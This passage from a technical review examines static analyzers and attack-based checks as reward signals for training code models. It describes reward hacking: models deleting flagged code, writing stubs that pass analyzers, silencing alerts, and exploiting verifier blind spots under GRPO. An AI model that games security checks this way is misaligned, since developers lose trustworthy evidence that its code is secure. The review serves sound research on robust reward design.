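An analyzer can get the overall share of secure programs right while misjudging many individual programs. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o (size undisclosed), people judged 61% secure and Semgrep passed 60%. These shares were close because Semgrep missed roughly 200 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged roughly 200 secure ones. Its recall for vulnerable programs was only 54%, and its precision was 52%.

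An analyzer's errors may do little harm in a survey of how many models write secure code, because missed flaws and false alarms can offset each other in the total. In training, the analyzer's result for each program sets that program's reward, so a false alarm on one program doesn't correct for a missed flaw in another.

CodeQL flagged fewer programs, with a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%. From these figures, its false-alarm rate was about 11%, compared with 31% for Semgrep. For both tools, $R-f$ was therefore a little over 20 points, much better than in the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues. The human reviewers checked each program only for the one weakness its task was meant to provoke, which may explain part of the difference. (The paper's recall and precision imply that CodeQL agreed with people on about 68% of programs, not the 61% it reports.)

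Which group of programs looks safer can also depend on the checker. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared C++ solutions by people with solutions by three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The static analyzer cppcheck flagged 45% of the human programs and, depending on the model, 34% to 46% of the models' programs, so the two groups looked about equally safe. Sanitizers, which check programs as they run, found violations in 9.3% of the models' programs and 2.6% of the human ones.

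The bounded model checker ESBMC gave yet another ranking. Among the programs it could decide, it found violations slightly more often in the human code. It reached no verdict on about 60% of the programs, and the sanitizers checked only the paths that the tests ran, so neither method fully measures safety. Of the programs that both methods checked, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. A model trained to satisfy one of these checks could easily keep making the errors that the other finds.

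### Showing alerts to a model without training it

Lunghi and colleagues also tested whether alerts help a model write more secure code. They ran Semgrep after each line the model wrote, without training any model. When an alert appeared, their program deleted the flagged code, showed the model the alert, and had it continue from an earlier point. In the Steering method, the prompt then contained the alert and advice on fixing it. In the Comment method, the code contained a comment stating that the problem would be avoided.

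Steering and Comment were compared with three existing methods that work on finished programs. FDSP gives the model the analyzer's report and asks for several possible repairs. PromSec rewrites the prompt until Bandit finds nothing, and Self-Refine has the model criticize its own code without an analyzer. Compared with writing the program once, Steering and Comment used at most 1.9 times as many output tokens, and PromSec used up to 24 times as many.

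The table shows the percentage of RiskyPy tasks in each category without guidance and with Steering.

| Model | Works | Works, no alerts | Works, judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 72.6 → 57.5 | 17.8 → 39.7 | 31.5 → 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6 → 62.6 | 19.2 → 44.3 | 34.7 → 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3 → 82.2 | 10.0 → 57.1 | 52.5 → 64.4 |

Steering greatly improved all three models when measured by the analyzers, but the independent judge's ratings showed an improvement only for DeepSeek, of 12 points compared with 47 by the analyzers. Steering, Comment and two versions of FDSP were each tried on three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of working programs judged secure rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

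A larger sample might have shown another significant gain, but it would probably not have changed the overall result, because the share of working, secure programs was lower with guidance than without it in seven of the other ten comparisons. Much of the improvement may have come from giving the model another pass to address security, since Self-Refine raised DeepSeek's share by 11 points without an analyzer.

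The false alarms explain much of the difference between the two measures. Of DeepSeek's 189 working programs with an alert, the judge had already classed 99 as secure. Editing one of these to remove the alert raises the count of clean programs without making the program safer, and may break it.

### What "silenced" means

To see how Steering produced these results, Lunghi and colleagues compared the final program with the one written without guidance for each rule that had interrupted the model. They called the outcome "solved" if a working but insecure program became secure, still worked and no longer triggered the rule, and "silenced" if the final program worked and no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure.

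Across the three task sets, between 6% and 9% of the cases for each model were silenced, meaning that the alert disappeared but the program as a whole was still judged insecure. Suppose a program uses an unsafe XML parser, which the analyzer flags, and also lets users choose which file to open. If the model replaces the parser properly but leaves the file problem alone, the case counts as silenced even though the flagged flaw is gone. The share of silenced cases is therefore an upper limit on how often a flagged flaw survived without its alert. Such a flaw can survive because the fix was incomplete, so the share does not show how often models hid flaws from the analyzer, as with the suppression comments described earlier.

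Steering's success depended on the model and the repair required. Replacing the XML parser usually takes a small, local change. DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2 programs. Python's `eval` is harder to replace because the model has to rebuild whatever the program used it for. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke no programs, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did little better than the 14-billion-parameter one, so size alone did not determine success. DeepSeek is also newer and from another developer, which makes it hard to tell what caused the difference.

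### When the alert contradicts the task

The most frequent alert on BaxBench concerned something the task required. Each application runs in a container, an isolated environment, and has to accept connections from outside it. In Python, this usually means telling the server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which Semgrep flags because it exposes the server to the network:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)    # works as required, but has an alert
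app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)  # no alert, but unreachable from outside
```

Under steering, the models were instructed to follow an alert's advice only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the analyzer rule fired and the original application worked. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. The share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

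The share of applications successfully attacked also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but mainly because the attackers could no longer connect. Running real attacks is a much stronger test than matching patterns, but a server that nobody can reach still passes if either test is used alone.

The study's outcome labels understate this damage because a case is labeled "did nothing" if the original program was already secure, even if Steering then broke it. DeepSeek had about 45 fewer working applications over the three runs, but only 18 cases were labeled as broken.

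A reward built on the same rule would train the model to make the same mistake. Suppose the policy writes eight applications that differ only in the address they listen on, with six using `0.0.0.0` and two using `127.0.0.1`. With a reward of 1 for a clean report, GRPO gives the two unreachable applications an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones −0.58. More samples would not average out the error, because the rule flags `0.0.0.0` every time. The effect could also last longer than that of a bad prompt, since training changes the model itself and the habit would remain after the analyzer was removed.

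Adding functional tests helps only if they connect from outside the container. Even then, an equally weighted hybrid reward has the tie described earlier, so a correct application with an alert earns no more than one without alerts that fails every test. The simplest fix is to switch off the rule for tasks that need the flagged behavior, but someone has to identify those tasks, and the check is then no longer fully generic. Toolmakers sometimes correct such rules. Joos and colleagues note that a later version of SonarQube makes an exception for the private field that an earlier version wrongly reported as unused.

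Models do not act on every alert. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses chosen while the program runs, but many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in 53% of those cases.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven model configurations C and C++ functions to review for vulnerabilities, along with analyzer notes, some of them deliberately false. A false claim that a safety check was present reduced the share of real vulnerabilities the models found by up to 19 percentage points. A false claim that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

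The two results are compatible. A reviewer can disprove a claim that a check is missing by reading the function. By contrast, the alert about `0.0.0.0` is true of the code, and only the task's requirements show that the address is acceptable. A model writing code can also end the conflict by changing the line, which a reviewer cannot do. Liu and Gao's results suggest another risk when a model reviews code after an analyzer, since a false assurance of safety could make the model less careful.

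### Clean reports on code that no longer works

Several established methods for making generated code more secure appear to succeed partly because they produce broken programs. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and CodeGuard+ using three analyzers. Earlier evaluations had often measured security on one set of tasks and whether the code worked on another, but this study measured both on the same programs.

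Results varied widely between analyzers. After SafeCoder training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs for the BigCodeBench tasks. CodeQL found no problems in 98.8% of these programs, Bandit in 74.8%, and Bearer in 65.4%.

The researchers then checked a sample of programs from Mistral-7B with SVEN by hand. They also asked two language models to judge the sample. The published counts cover 42 programs, half of them insecure:

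| Checker | Insecure programs flagged, of 21 | Secure programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL raised no false alarms here, but as a reward signal it would have given full reward to 19 of the 21 insecure programs. Llama found every vulnerability by flagging every program, so a model could not have learned anything from its verdicts. Bearer had the highest $R-f$, at 14 points, although in a sample this small its lead could be chance.

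To find out how programs lost their alerts, Dai and colleagues looked at one 16-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, on BigCodeBench. They collected the tasks where its original program worked but had an alert, and the program written with a security method had no alert but no longer worked. The table shows how often the method had simply removed the code behind the alert:

| Method | Clean but broken programs | Code removed |
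|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

In one example, the task was to create files containing random numbers. The original program did this but used an unchecked directory name. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the function's first line, a stub that any of these analyzers would accept.

A method that makes more programs pass an analyzer can still reduce the share that pass both security analysis and functional tests. With GPT-3.5, PromSec raised the share of BigCodeBench programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all their tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the share that passed both the tests and all three analyzers fell from 32% to 24%. Many of the models in this study are small or old by 2026 standards, so the losses may differ in size for current models.

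In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap on a set of Python tasks whose tests check both function and security. They ran SVEN on CodeGen models of up to 6 billion parameters, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5. The table gives each result as a percentage of all the programs the method should have produced.

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
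|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds no problem | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Bandit finds no problem | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Passes the tests for function and security | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that CodeQL overestimates security by a factor of 7 to 22. The arithmetic is correct, but the factor is a misleading measure of CodeQL's errors because it counts a harmless program that crashes against CodeQL, which was never meant to check whether a program works. The tests also combine function and security in one result, so they don't show how many of the failing programs had a vulnerability that CodeQL missed. The paper also gives figures for programs that pass every analyzer and every test, but these are higher than the pass rates for the tests alone, which is impossible, so the table above is safer to use.

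One of PromSec's programs was supposed to read data from a web request, but it treated the request as a different type of object and crashed as soon as a test called it. CodeQL, Bandit and a GPT-4o judge all classed it as secure. Considering security alone, that label may have been correct, since code that crashes before it handles any data is hard to exploit. But a reward based on any of the three would have given this broken program the maximum score.

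## When the analyzer reward rises and security does not

If an analyzer misses a type of flaw, programs with that flaw earn the full reward, and training can make that flaw more common while the reward rises.

### How training finds a blind spot

Suppose an analyzer has a rule against putting a variable into a database query with an f-string, but no rule against doing the same with the older `%` operator:

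```python
cur.execute(f"SELECT price FROM rooms WHERE type = '{room}'")    # alert
cur.execute("SELECT price FROM rooms WHERE type = '%s'" % room)  # same flaw, no alert
cur.execute("SELECT price FROM rooms WHERE type = ?", (room,))   # safe, no alert
```

The second and third lines earn the same reward. If the model already writes the second more often, training will probably increase its use faster than the third's. This can happen even if the model has no information about the analyzer and no plan to deceive it.

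Suppose an analyzer detects one third of real flaws, and a typical group of eight programs contains two secure ones, two with a flaw it reports and four with a flaw it misses. If the reward is 1 for a clean report and 0 for an alert, GRPO gives each of the six programs with a clean report an advantage of +0.58 and each flagged program −1.73. The advantages total +1.15 for the secure programs and +2.31 for the programs with a missed flaw, because there are twice as many programs with a missed flaw as secure ones.

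In the ideal policy described earlier, both kinds of clean program would grow by the same factor, and the secure share would rise from 25% to 33%. A simple model of actual updates gives a different result. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each kind of program, a kind's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, and each update moves the scores in proportion to the totals above. Without a clip or a KL penalty, the shares change like this:

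| | Clean reports | Secure | Flaw missed | Flaw reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Early | 87% | 25% | 61% | 13% |
| Later | 93% | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| Later still | 98% | 16% | 82% | 2% |

A developer who watched only the analyzer would see steady progress, but the share of secure programs hardly moves at first and then falls by about a third. This result depends heavily on the starting shares, since the same process would have spread the secure version if it had been the most common clean program.

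A real network is much more complicated than three scores, but researchers have seen GRPO favor common answers on other tasks. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs, checking each proof with a proof checker. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that the model already found likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. The trained model proved more theorems than the original when it had up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had hundreds.

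He and colleagues note that the GRPO formula doesn't itself favor likely answers, and they suspect the bias is a side effect of how the optimizer works. *ReCo* (2026), which studies reasoning models, attributes the bias partly to repetition, as in the example above, because an answer that appears more often in the samples receives more of the total update.

With a proof checker, this bias reduces only variety, because every accepted answer is correct. An analyzer can accept insecure code, so the bias can reduce security too. The remedy that He and colleagues propose, a larger reward for accepted answers that the model finds unlikely, would not be safe with an analyzer. It might promote a rare secure program, but it would promote a rare stub just as much.

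### A learned scorer and a reward from attacks

In October 2026, Le and colleagues tested how reliable different security rewards are in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on SecCodePLT+, one of the task sets that Yao and colleagues used for REAL. Half of each program's reward was the share of unit tests it passed. The other half came from one of three security checks or from the average of two.

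The first check was REAL's static detector. The second was a learned scorer built by Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. It reads code one block at a time and gives each block a score $r_t$, which is the estimated probability that the block is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable. The score for the whole program is a weighted average in which risky blocks count most:

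$$R = \sum_t w_t\, r_t, \qquad w_t \propto e^{-r_t/\tau}$$

For three blocks that score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6, the plain average is 0.4. With the temperature $\tau$ set to 0.5, the weighted average is −0.46, so the two high scores don't offset the low one.

Yu and colleagues took their labels from human annotators, from comparisons of vulnerable code with its fixed version, and from analyzers such as CodeQL. A scorer trained on an analyzer's labels can miss the same flaws the analyzer missed, because they appear in the data as safe code. It can also learn to judge code by an irrelevant feature such as length. In two of the available datasets, the vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as the secure ones, so Yu and colleagues left both out of training. A scorer trained on them could have learned to treat short code as safe, which would reward a model for writing stubs.

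They tested the scorer on finding flaws and choosing among candidate programs, but did not use it as a reward. When it ranked 20 candidates from Qwen2.5 generators with 7 and 32 billion parameters, they report a gain of about 13 points in the joint rate on CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security. Ranking puts much less optimization pressure on the scorer than training does, because choosing one program out of 20 can make any kind of program at most 20 times as common, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

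*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* also favors a learned judge, arguing that analyzers are a poor fit for reinforcement learning because they cover a fixed list of weaknesses, run slowly, and often need code that compiles. Its 8-billion-parameter judge found 81% of the flaws on average across four benchmarks, missing fewer than a typical analyzer does, but only 59% of its alerts were correct.

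The third check, FALCON, is Le and colleagues' own method. It runs attacks on the program in four steps:

1. A language model, the attacker, writes short scripts called probes. Each one calls the code with a hostile input or in a hostile setting, such as a folder with a secret file placed just outside it. The attacker doesn't say what the correct output would be.
2. A filter discards misleading probes. Some replace the function they are supposed to test, and others read the secret file themselves and then report a leak.
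3. The remaining probes run in a sandbox, which records what the program did, including any commands or queries it tried to send.
4. A verifier looks for harm in that record. It first checks for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 hand-written detectors. For example, the detector for SQL injection looks for the probe's text inside the query itself, where it could act as code.

This would catch both unsafe hotel-room queries, because the injected text reaches the database either way. When developers use FALCON to repair code, a language model judges any records the detectors can't settle. Le and colleagues left that judge out of training because they expected its false alarms to push the model toward overly defensive code that works less well. The security reward was 0 if a probe triggered a confirmed violation and 1 otherwise, even if no probe produced usable evidence.

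### Six rewards on the same held-out tests

Le and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and graded the results on the 164 held-out tasks, using the benchmark's own unit and safety tests. The table gives the joint rate, the percentage of tasks whose program passed both kinds of test.

| Security half of the reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's detector | 38.8 | 57.1 |
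| Learned scorer | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| REAL's detector and learned scorer | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON and REAL's detector | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and learned scorer | 52.0 | 77.3 |

All six policies steadily increased their own reward, but this was a poor predictor of how they would rank on the held-out tests. At 3 billion parameters, the policies trained with REAL's detector alone or the learned scorer alone got worse on these tests late in training, while their reward kept rising. The gap between REAL's detector and FALCON was about 11 points at both model sizes.

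Averaging the detector and the scorer gave no improvement over the detector alone, possibly because they miss many of the same flaws, though the study doesn't measure the overlap. Adding FALCON to either one helped at both sizes. If the detector accepts the `%` query but an attack exposes it, the average gives that program half the security reward and a safe query the full reward, whereas the detector alone would reward them equally.

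### Did the analyzer reward help at all?

The untrained models did much worse. Yao and colleagues measured a joint rate of 11.0% at both sizes on the same 164 tasks, but they graded security with their own detector, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the table. Their unit-test results are safer to compare, because a joint rate can't be higher than the unit-test pass rate. Before training, the two models passed the unit tests on 28.0% and 29.9% of the tasks. The policies trained with REAL's detector reached joint rates of 38.8% and 57.1%, so they almost certainly improved, assuming both studies used the same versions of the models.

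It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from the detector. None of the six policies was trained on unit tests alone. Such training can raise the joint rate by making more programs work, since some of those programs will happen to be secure. The experiment therefore shows that REAL's detector is a worse security reward than FALCON, but it does not show that the detector is better than no security reward.

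The late decline at 3 billion parameters also has several possible explanations. Le and colleagues say it is consistent with reward overoptimization, in which a policy keeps improving on an imperfect reward after it has stopped improving on the real goal. The blind-spot example above follows the same pattern. But a joint rate can fall either because programs become less secure or because fewer of them work, and false alarms could reduce the number that work. The models also trained on the same 655 tasks 50 times, so they may have partly memorized them. Memorization alone would not explain why FALCON did better under the same schedule, but it could have contributed to the decline.

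FALCON's advantage may come as much from avoiding false alarms as from finding more flaws. Its reward penalizes a program only after an attack has visibly worked, so it rarely penalizes correct code. Separate functional and security scores for the six policies would help test this explanation.

### Repairing code with the same kinds of feedback

Le and colleagues also compared security checks without training a model. GPT-5.4 mini (size undisclosed) wrote programs for CWEval's 119 tasks in five languages, then revised them over five rounds using feedback from one check. They measured how much the share of programs that passed the check rose, and how much the joint rate rose on CWEval's hidden tests.

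| Source of feedback | Gain according to the check | Gain in joint rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacker's tests with expected outputs | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The language model's verdicts were the most misleading. It judged 19 more programs secure, but the hidden tests showed no net change. With CodeQL's feedback, six more programs passed its own checks and eight more passed the hidden tests, so it did not overstate the improvement. Its feedback was reliable in this experiment but not very useful, because it seldom flagged anything.

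A separate test on CWEval measures how often each method misses a flaw or raises a false alarm. The programs came from three GPT-5 models of undisclosed size.

| Method | Insecure cases flagged | Secure cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading the code | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reading a record of the run | 99.8% | 23.9% |
| FALCON's crash check and detectors, reading the same record | 97.4% | 2.3% |

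CodeQL found about one in three insecure cases, the rate assumed in the example above. That result doesn't directly explain the training experiment, which used REAL's detector and different tasks.

The table also overstates how well FALCON would perform in use. Its verifier received records of runs on CWEval's own test inputs, which the benchmark's designers chose to expose flaws, while CodeQL had to find the flaws from the code alone. In practice, FALCON's attacker must first find an input that exposes a flaw. When GPT-5.4 attacked programs it had written, it found a violation in 20% of the tasks with one probe and in 40% when asked for 10 to 20. A smaller attacker, with 20 billion parameters, never exceeded 17%. Many of the programs were secure, so these figures aren't detection rates, but they show how much the results depend on the attacker.

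### Where attacks fall short

FALCON can also miss insecure code. A program can pass because it is secure or because nobody tried the right attack, and the training reward is the same in both cases. The 21 detectors cover only the kinds of harm their designers specified.

Training against fixed probes adds another weakness. To save time, Le and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model read the untrained model's solutions and write one set of probes for each task, then tested every later program against that set. A policy could learn to reject the particular strings in those probes without fixing the flaw, or restructure its code so that the probes no longer reach it. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest writing new probes during training.

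They also designed the winning method. They say they wrote the detectors from public descriptions of each weakness without consulting the benchmark's tests, and all six policies shared the same training settings. But the held-out safety tests resemble FALCON, because both run the program and look for unsafe behavior, so they may miss the same flaws. Yao and colleagues compared their detector with safety tests as rewards, graded security with the detector, and found that the detector was the better reward. In each study, the winning reward was the one most like the grader. An independent group grading all six policies with a third method, such as review by security experts, would provide better evidence.

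The gains were also smaller on larger programs. SusVibes has 186 tasks in which an agent changes a real Python project. FALCON's feedback raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 met the benchmark's security standard from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three agent systems. In one of those systems, before any feedback, GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 93.0% of tasks but the security standard on only 28.5%, so many working solutions still had security flaws to find.

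### Errors that repeat

General research on faulty verifiers helps explain why an analyzer's error rates are a poor predictor of training results. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors, which are equally likely for all wrong answers, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the answer. Earlier theorists treated errors as random and concluded that a model can still learn perfectly, only more slowly, as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For an analyzer, that means its recall must exceed its false-alarm rate. CodeQL would meet this condition, since its recall on CWEval is 15.6 points higher than its false-alarm rate.

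But an analyzer's errors are systematic. It misses the `%` query every time, and a policy can learn to write that query every time.

To study such errors, Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic instead of code. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which a perfect checker raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. They then put specific faults into the checker:

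| Fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Errs at random at a fixed rate | slower progress, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | slower progress, similar final result |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close | stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | falls almost to zero |

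The last two faults look alike but had very different effects. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly kept its correct reasoning. With "python", it wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and could no longer do the sums.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers with a certain feature would have under a perfect verifier:

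$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers with feature $t$ and $A^*$ is the true advantage. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as the feature. Accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common from the start and had a negative conditional advantage. When such a phrase was rare, it usually died out and did no harm.

In the example with eight programs, a perfect security check would accept only the two secure ones, so each program with a missed flaw would have a true advantage of −0.58. Half of the programs have such a flaw. Missed flaws are therefore a common feature with a negative conditional advantage, the combination that led to collapse in the arithmetic experiments.

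A checker that makes fewer errors can still do more harm in training. When the checker accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3. The models probably learned to guess consistently high or low. By analogy, adding a rule to an analyzer could make training worse if the flaws it still misses all push the model toward the same bad habit.

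In these experiments, even extreme false alarms did less harm than missed errors. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo3 learned to add repeated words that evaded the language detector, and both still learned arithmetic. But those models could avoid the false alarm and still answer correctly, whereas a web server that must listen on `0.0.0.0` can't avoid Semgrep's alert about that address without failing its task. The arithmetic result is therefore weak evidence that false alarms do little harm in such cases.

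Using a perfect checker for one step in ten largely fixed the runs that would have stopped improving early. It only slowed the collapse, and preventing that required the perfect checker on every second step. No perfect security checker exists, and Egashira and colleagues say their findings still need testing on code generation.

### Looking for the faults before training

Developers can look for faults in a verifier before using it to train a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) deliberately generates many wrong answers and runs each through a loose and a strict version of a verifier. Any answer that only the loose version accepts points to a fault that a model could learn to exploit during training.

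Ray tested checkers for math answers, structured tool calls and small Python functions. The code checkers used unit tests, not static analysis. Ray planted faults in the loose version of each checker, so the high error rates of these versions aren't estimates for real tools. The loose code checker accepted 56% of the incorrect programs, partly because it counted a program as correct if it only printed the expected answer. In a step-by-step repair of that checker, requiring the function to return the answer cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero on the same set of programs.

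The faults were easy to find without seeing the verifier's code. Random search over a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for math and 98 of 100 for tool calls. A simple learning algorithm that chose among ready-made templates then earned 97% of the maximum reward on the math tasks, though only 17% of its answers were correct by the strict standard. Ray trained no language model, so these results show that the faults can be found through reward feedback, but not how quickly a language model in training would find them.

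The same approach could work for an analyzer. A developer could start with a flagged program that a known attack can exploit, rewrite the flagged line in many ways, and keep every version that the attack still exploits but the analyzer no longer flags. This would quickly find the `%` query. The developer would also need to check that the analyzer had parsed each program. In Ray's tests, the tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. An analyzer could make the opposite error, since a file it can't parse may produce no alerts and look clean.

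The results of Egashira and colleagues suggest that predicting the damage would require sampling programs from the model before training, as well as counting the insecure versions that the analyzer misses, because one missed flaw that already appears in half of the model's programs is a much bigger risk than a dozen that almost never appear.

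## Reward designs that keep the program useful

A better security check does not stop a model from writing stubs. FALCON's reward gives a stub the full security score because no attack on it succeeds. The stub's total reward depends on how the security score is combined with the measure of functionality.

### Adding the scores or gating one of them

Let $f$ be the share of unit tests a program passes, and let $q$ be 1 if the analyzer's report is clean and 0 if it contains an alert. The simplest hybrid reward is the average of the two. A gated reward instead lets the check count only as far as the program works:

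$$r = \frac{f\,(1+q)}{2}$$

Suppose a stub has no alerts but passes no tests, while a real attempt has one alert and passes 40% of its tests. The average gives the stub 0.5 and the attempt 0.2, whereas the gated reward gives the stub 0 and the attempt 0.2.

In a group of two such stubs and six such attempts, GRPO turns the averaged rewards into an advantage of +1.73 for each stub and −0.58 for each attempt. With the gate, each stub gets −1.73 and each attempt +0.58.

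Giving the check less weight in the sum helps only on some tasks. If the check has weight $\alpha$ and the tests have weight $1-\alpha$, the attempt beats the stub only when

$$\alpha < \frac{f}{1+f}$$

When attempts pass 40% of the tests, the check's weight must be below 29%. On a harder task where attempts pass 10%, it must be below 9%, so no single weight suits both easy and hard tasks.

The formula above is a soft gate, because a program that passes half the tests gets half the credit for being clean. A hard gate gives that credit only to programs that pass every test. The table compares both gates with the average. Its hard gate gives $f/2$ for tests and adds 0.5 if the program is clean and passes them all.

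| Program | Tests passed | Clean | Average | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | 0% | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Stub with a lucky constant | 20% | yes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Real attempt | 40% | no | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Working program | 100% | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Working program | 100% | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the soft gate, a clean program earns as much as a flagged one that passes twice as many tests, so the lucky stub ties with the real attempt. If the analyzer raises a false alarm about code the task requires, a model can also gain by removing that code, provided the program still passes more than half as many tests as before. With the hard gate, a working program with an alert always earns more than a broken one.

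Neither gate improves the tests or the analyzer, so the easiest way to earn the full reward may still be to hard-code the answers to known tests and use a comment to suppress the analyzer's alert.

A gate is also pointless for some checks, such as compiling. Any program that passes a test has already compiled, so every working program would get the same credit. Compiling is useful as partial credit for programs that don't work yet, as in the C-to-Rust experiment, where a compile term slightly improved a reward based on tests. A gate works better for an analyzer's verdict, because working programs can get different verdicts.

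### What a gate costs

A gated reward gives a model almost no signal about safety while the model is failing its tests. The simplest hard gate gives 0 to a program that fails any test, 0.5 to a working program with an analyzer alert, and 1 to a working program without one. If only one program in a group of eight works, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 whether or not it has an alert, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference between 0.5 and 1. The analyzer's result affects the update only when at least two programs in the group work.

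If each program works 25% of the time, independently of the others, 63% of groups contain at least two working programs. At 5%, about 6% of groups do. The soft gate excludes fewer groups because it requires only two programs that pass some tests, but it also gives nothing to a group in which every program fails every test.

Counting the check only for programs that pass every test discards few of its results when the model is strong, because most programs pass. If each program has a 90% chance of passing, all eight programs in a group pass 43% of the time. A reward based only on passing every test then gives all eight the same score, but the check can still favor those in which it finds no problems.

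Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested a hard gate in training, although the score behind it measured the quality of the model's reasoning rather than the safety of its code. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} = 1]\; R_{\text{proc}}$$

where $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted answer, $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 that a trained model gives the written reasoning.

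The hard gate was tested against two alternatives, adding the reasoning score to the reward and using a soft gate that multiplies the score by the share of tests passed. Over the first 500 steps of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the model's programs stopped improving. The score rose slowly with the hard gate, and the programs kept getting better.

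After full training, the model averaged 58.5% over several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for training with tests alone and 50.4% before training. A learned score for prose is probably easier to inflate than an analyzer's result, so the gap between gating and adding may be smaller for a generic check. But analyzer scores can also rise without the code improving. In the REAL study, the smallest model reached a clean rate of almost 100% on one task set while the number of working programs it produced fell by more than half.

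Another experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests a way to reduce the drawback. They combined CodeRL's reward ladder with the gated reward. After 400 steps, the model trained with both solved 27.1% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 25.3% for the gated reward alone and 24.1% for the ladder alone. The differences are small, but the combination also makes sense for safety. Partial credit for function stays outside the gate, so the model can learn from failed attempts, while credit for being clean stays inside.

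### Clean code that earns most of the reward

A useful question to ask of any reward is what the cheapest program is that earns all of it. *SecureCodeRL* passes this test on paper, since full reward requires a program that passes every test and has no alerts from Bandit. Its formula is

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

where $R_{\text{sec}}$ falls as Bandit reports more problems. But the functional score includes the partial credit described earlier, so the one-line program `print(0)` earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 even if it passes no tests. A correct program with the worst possible security score earns only 0.6.

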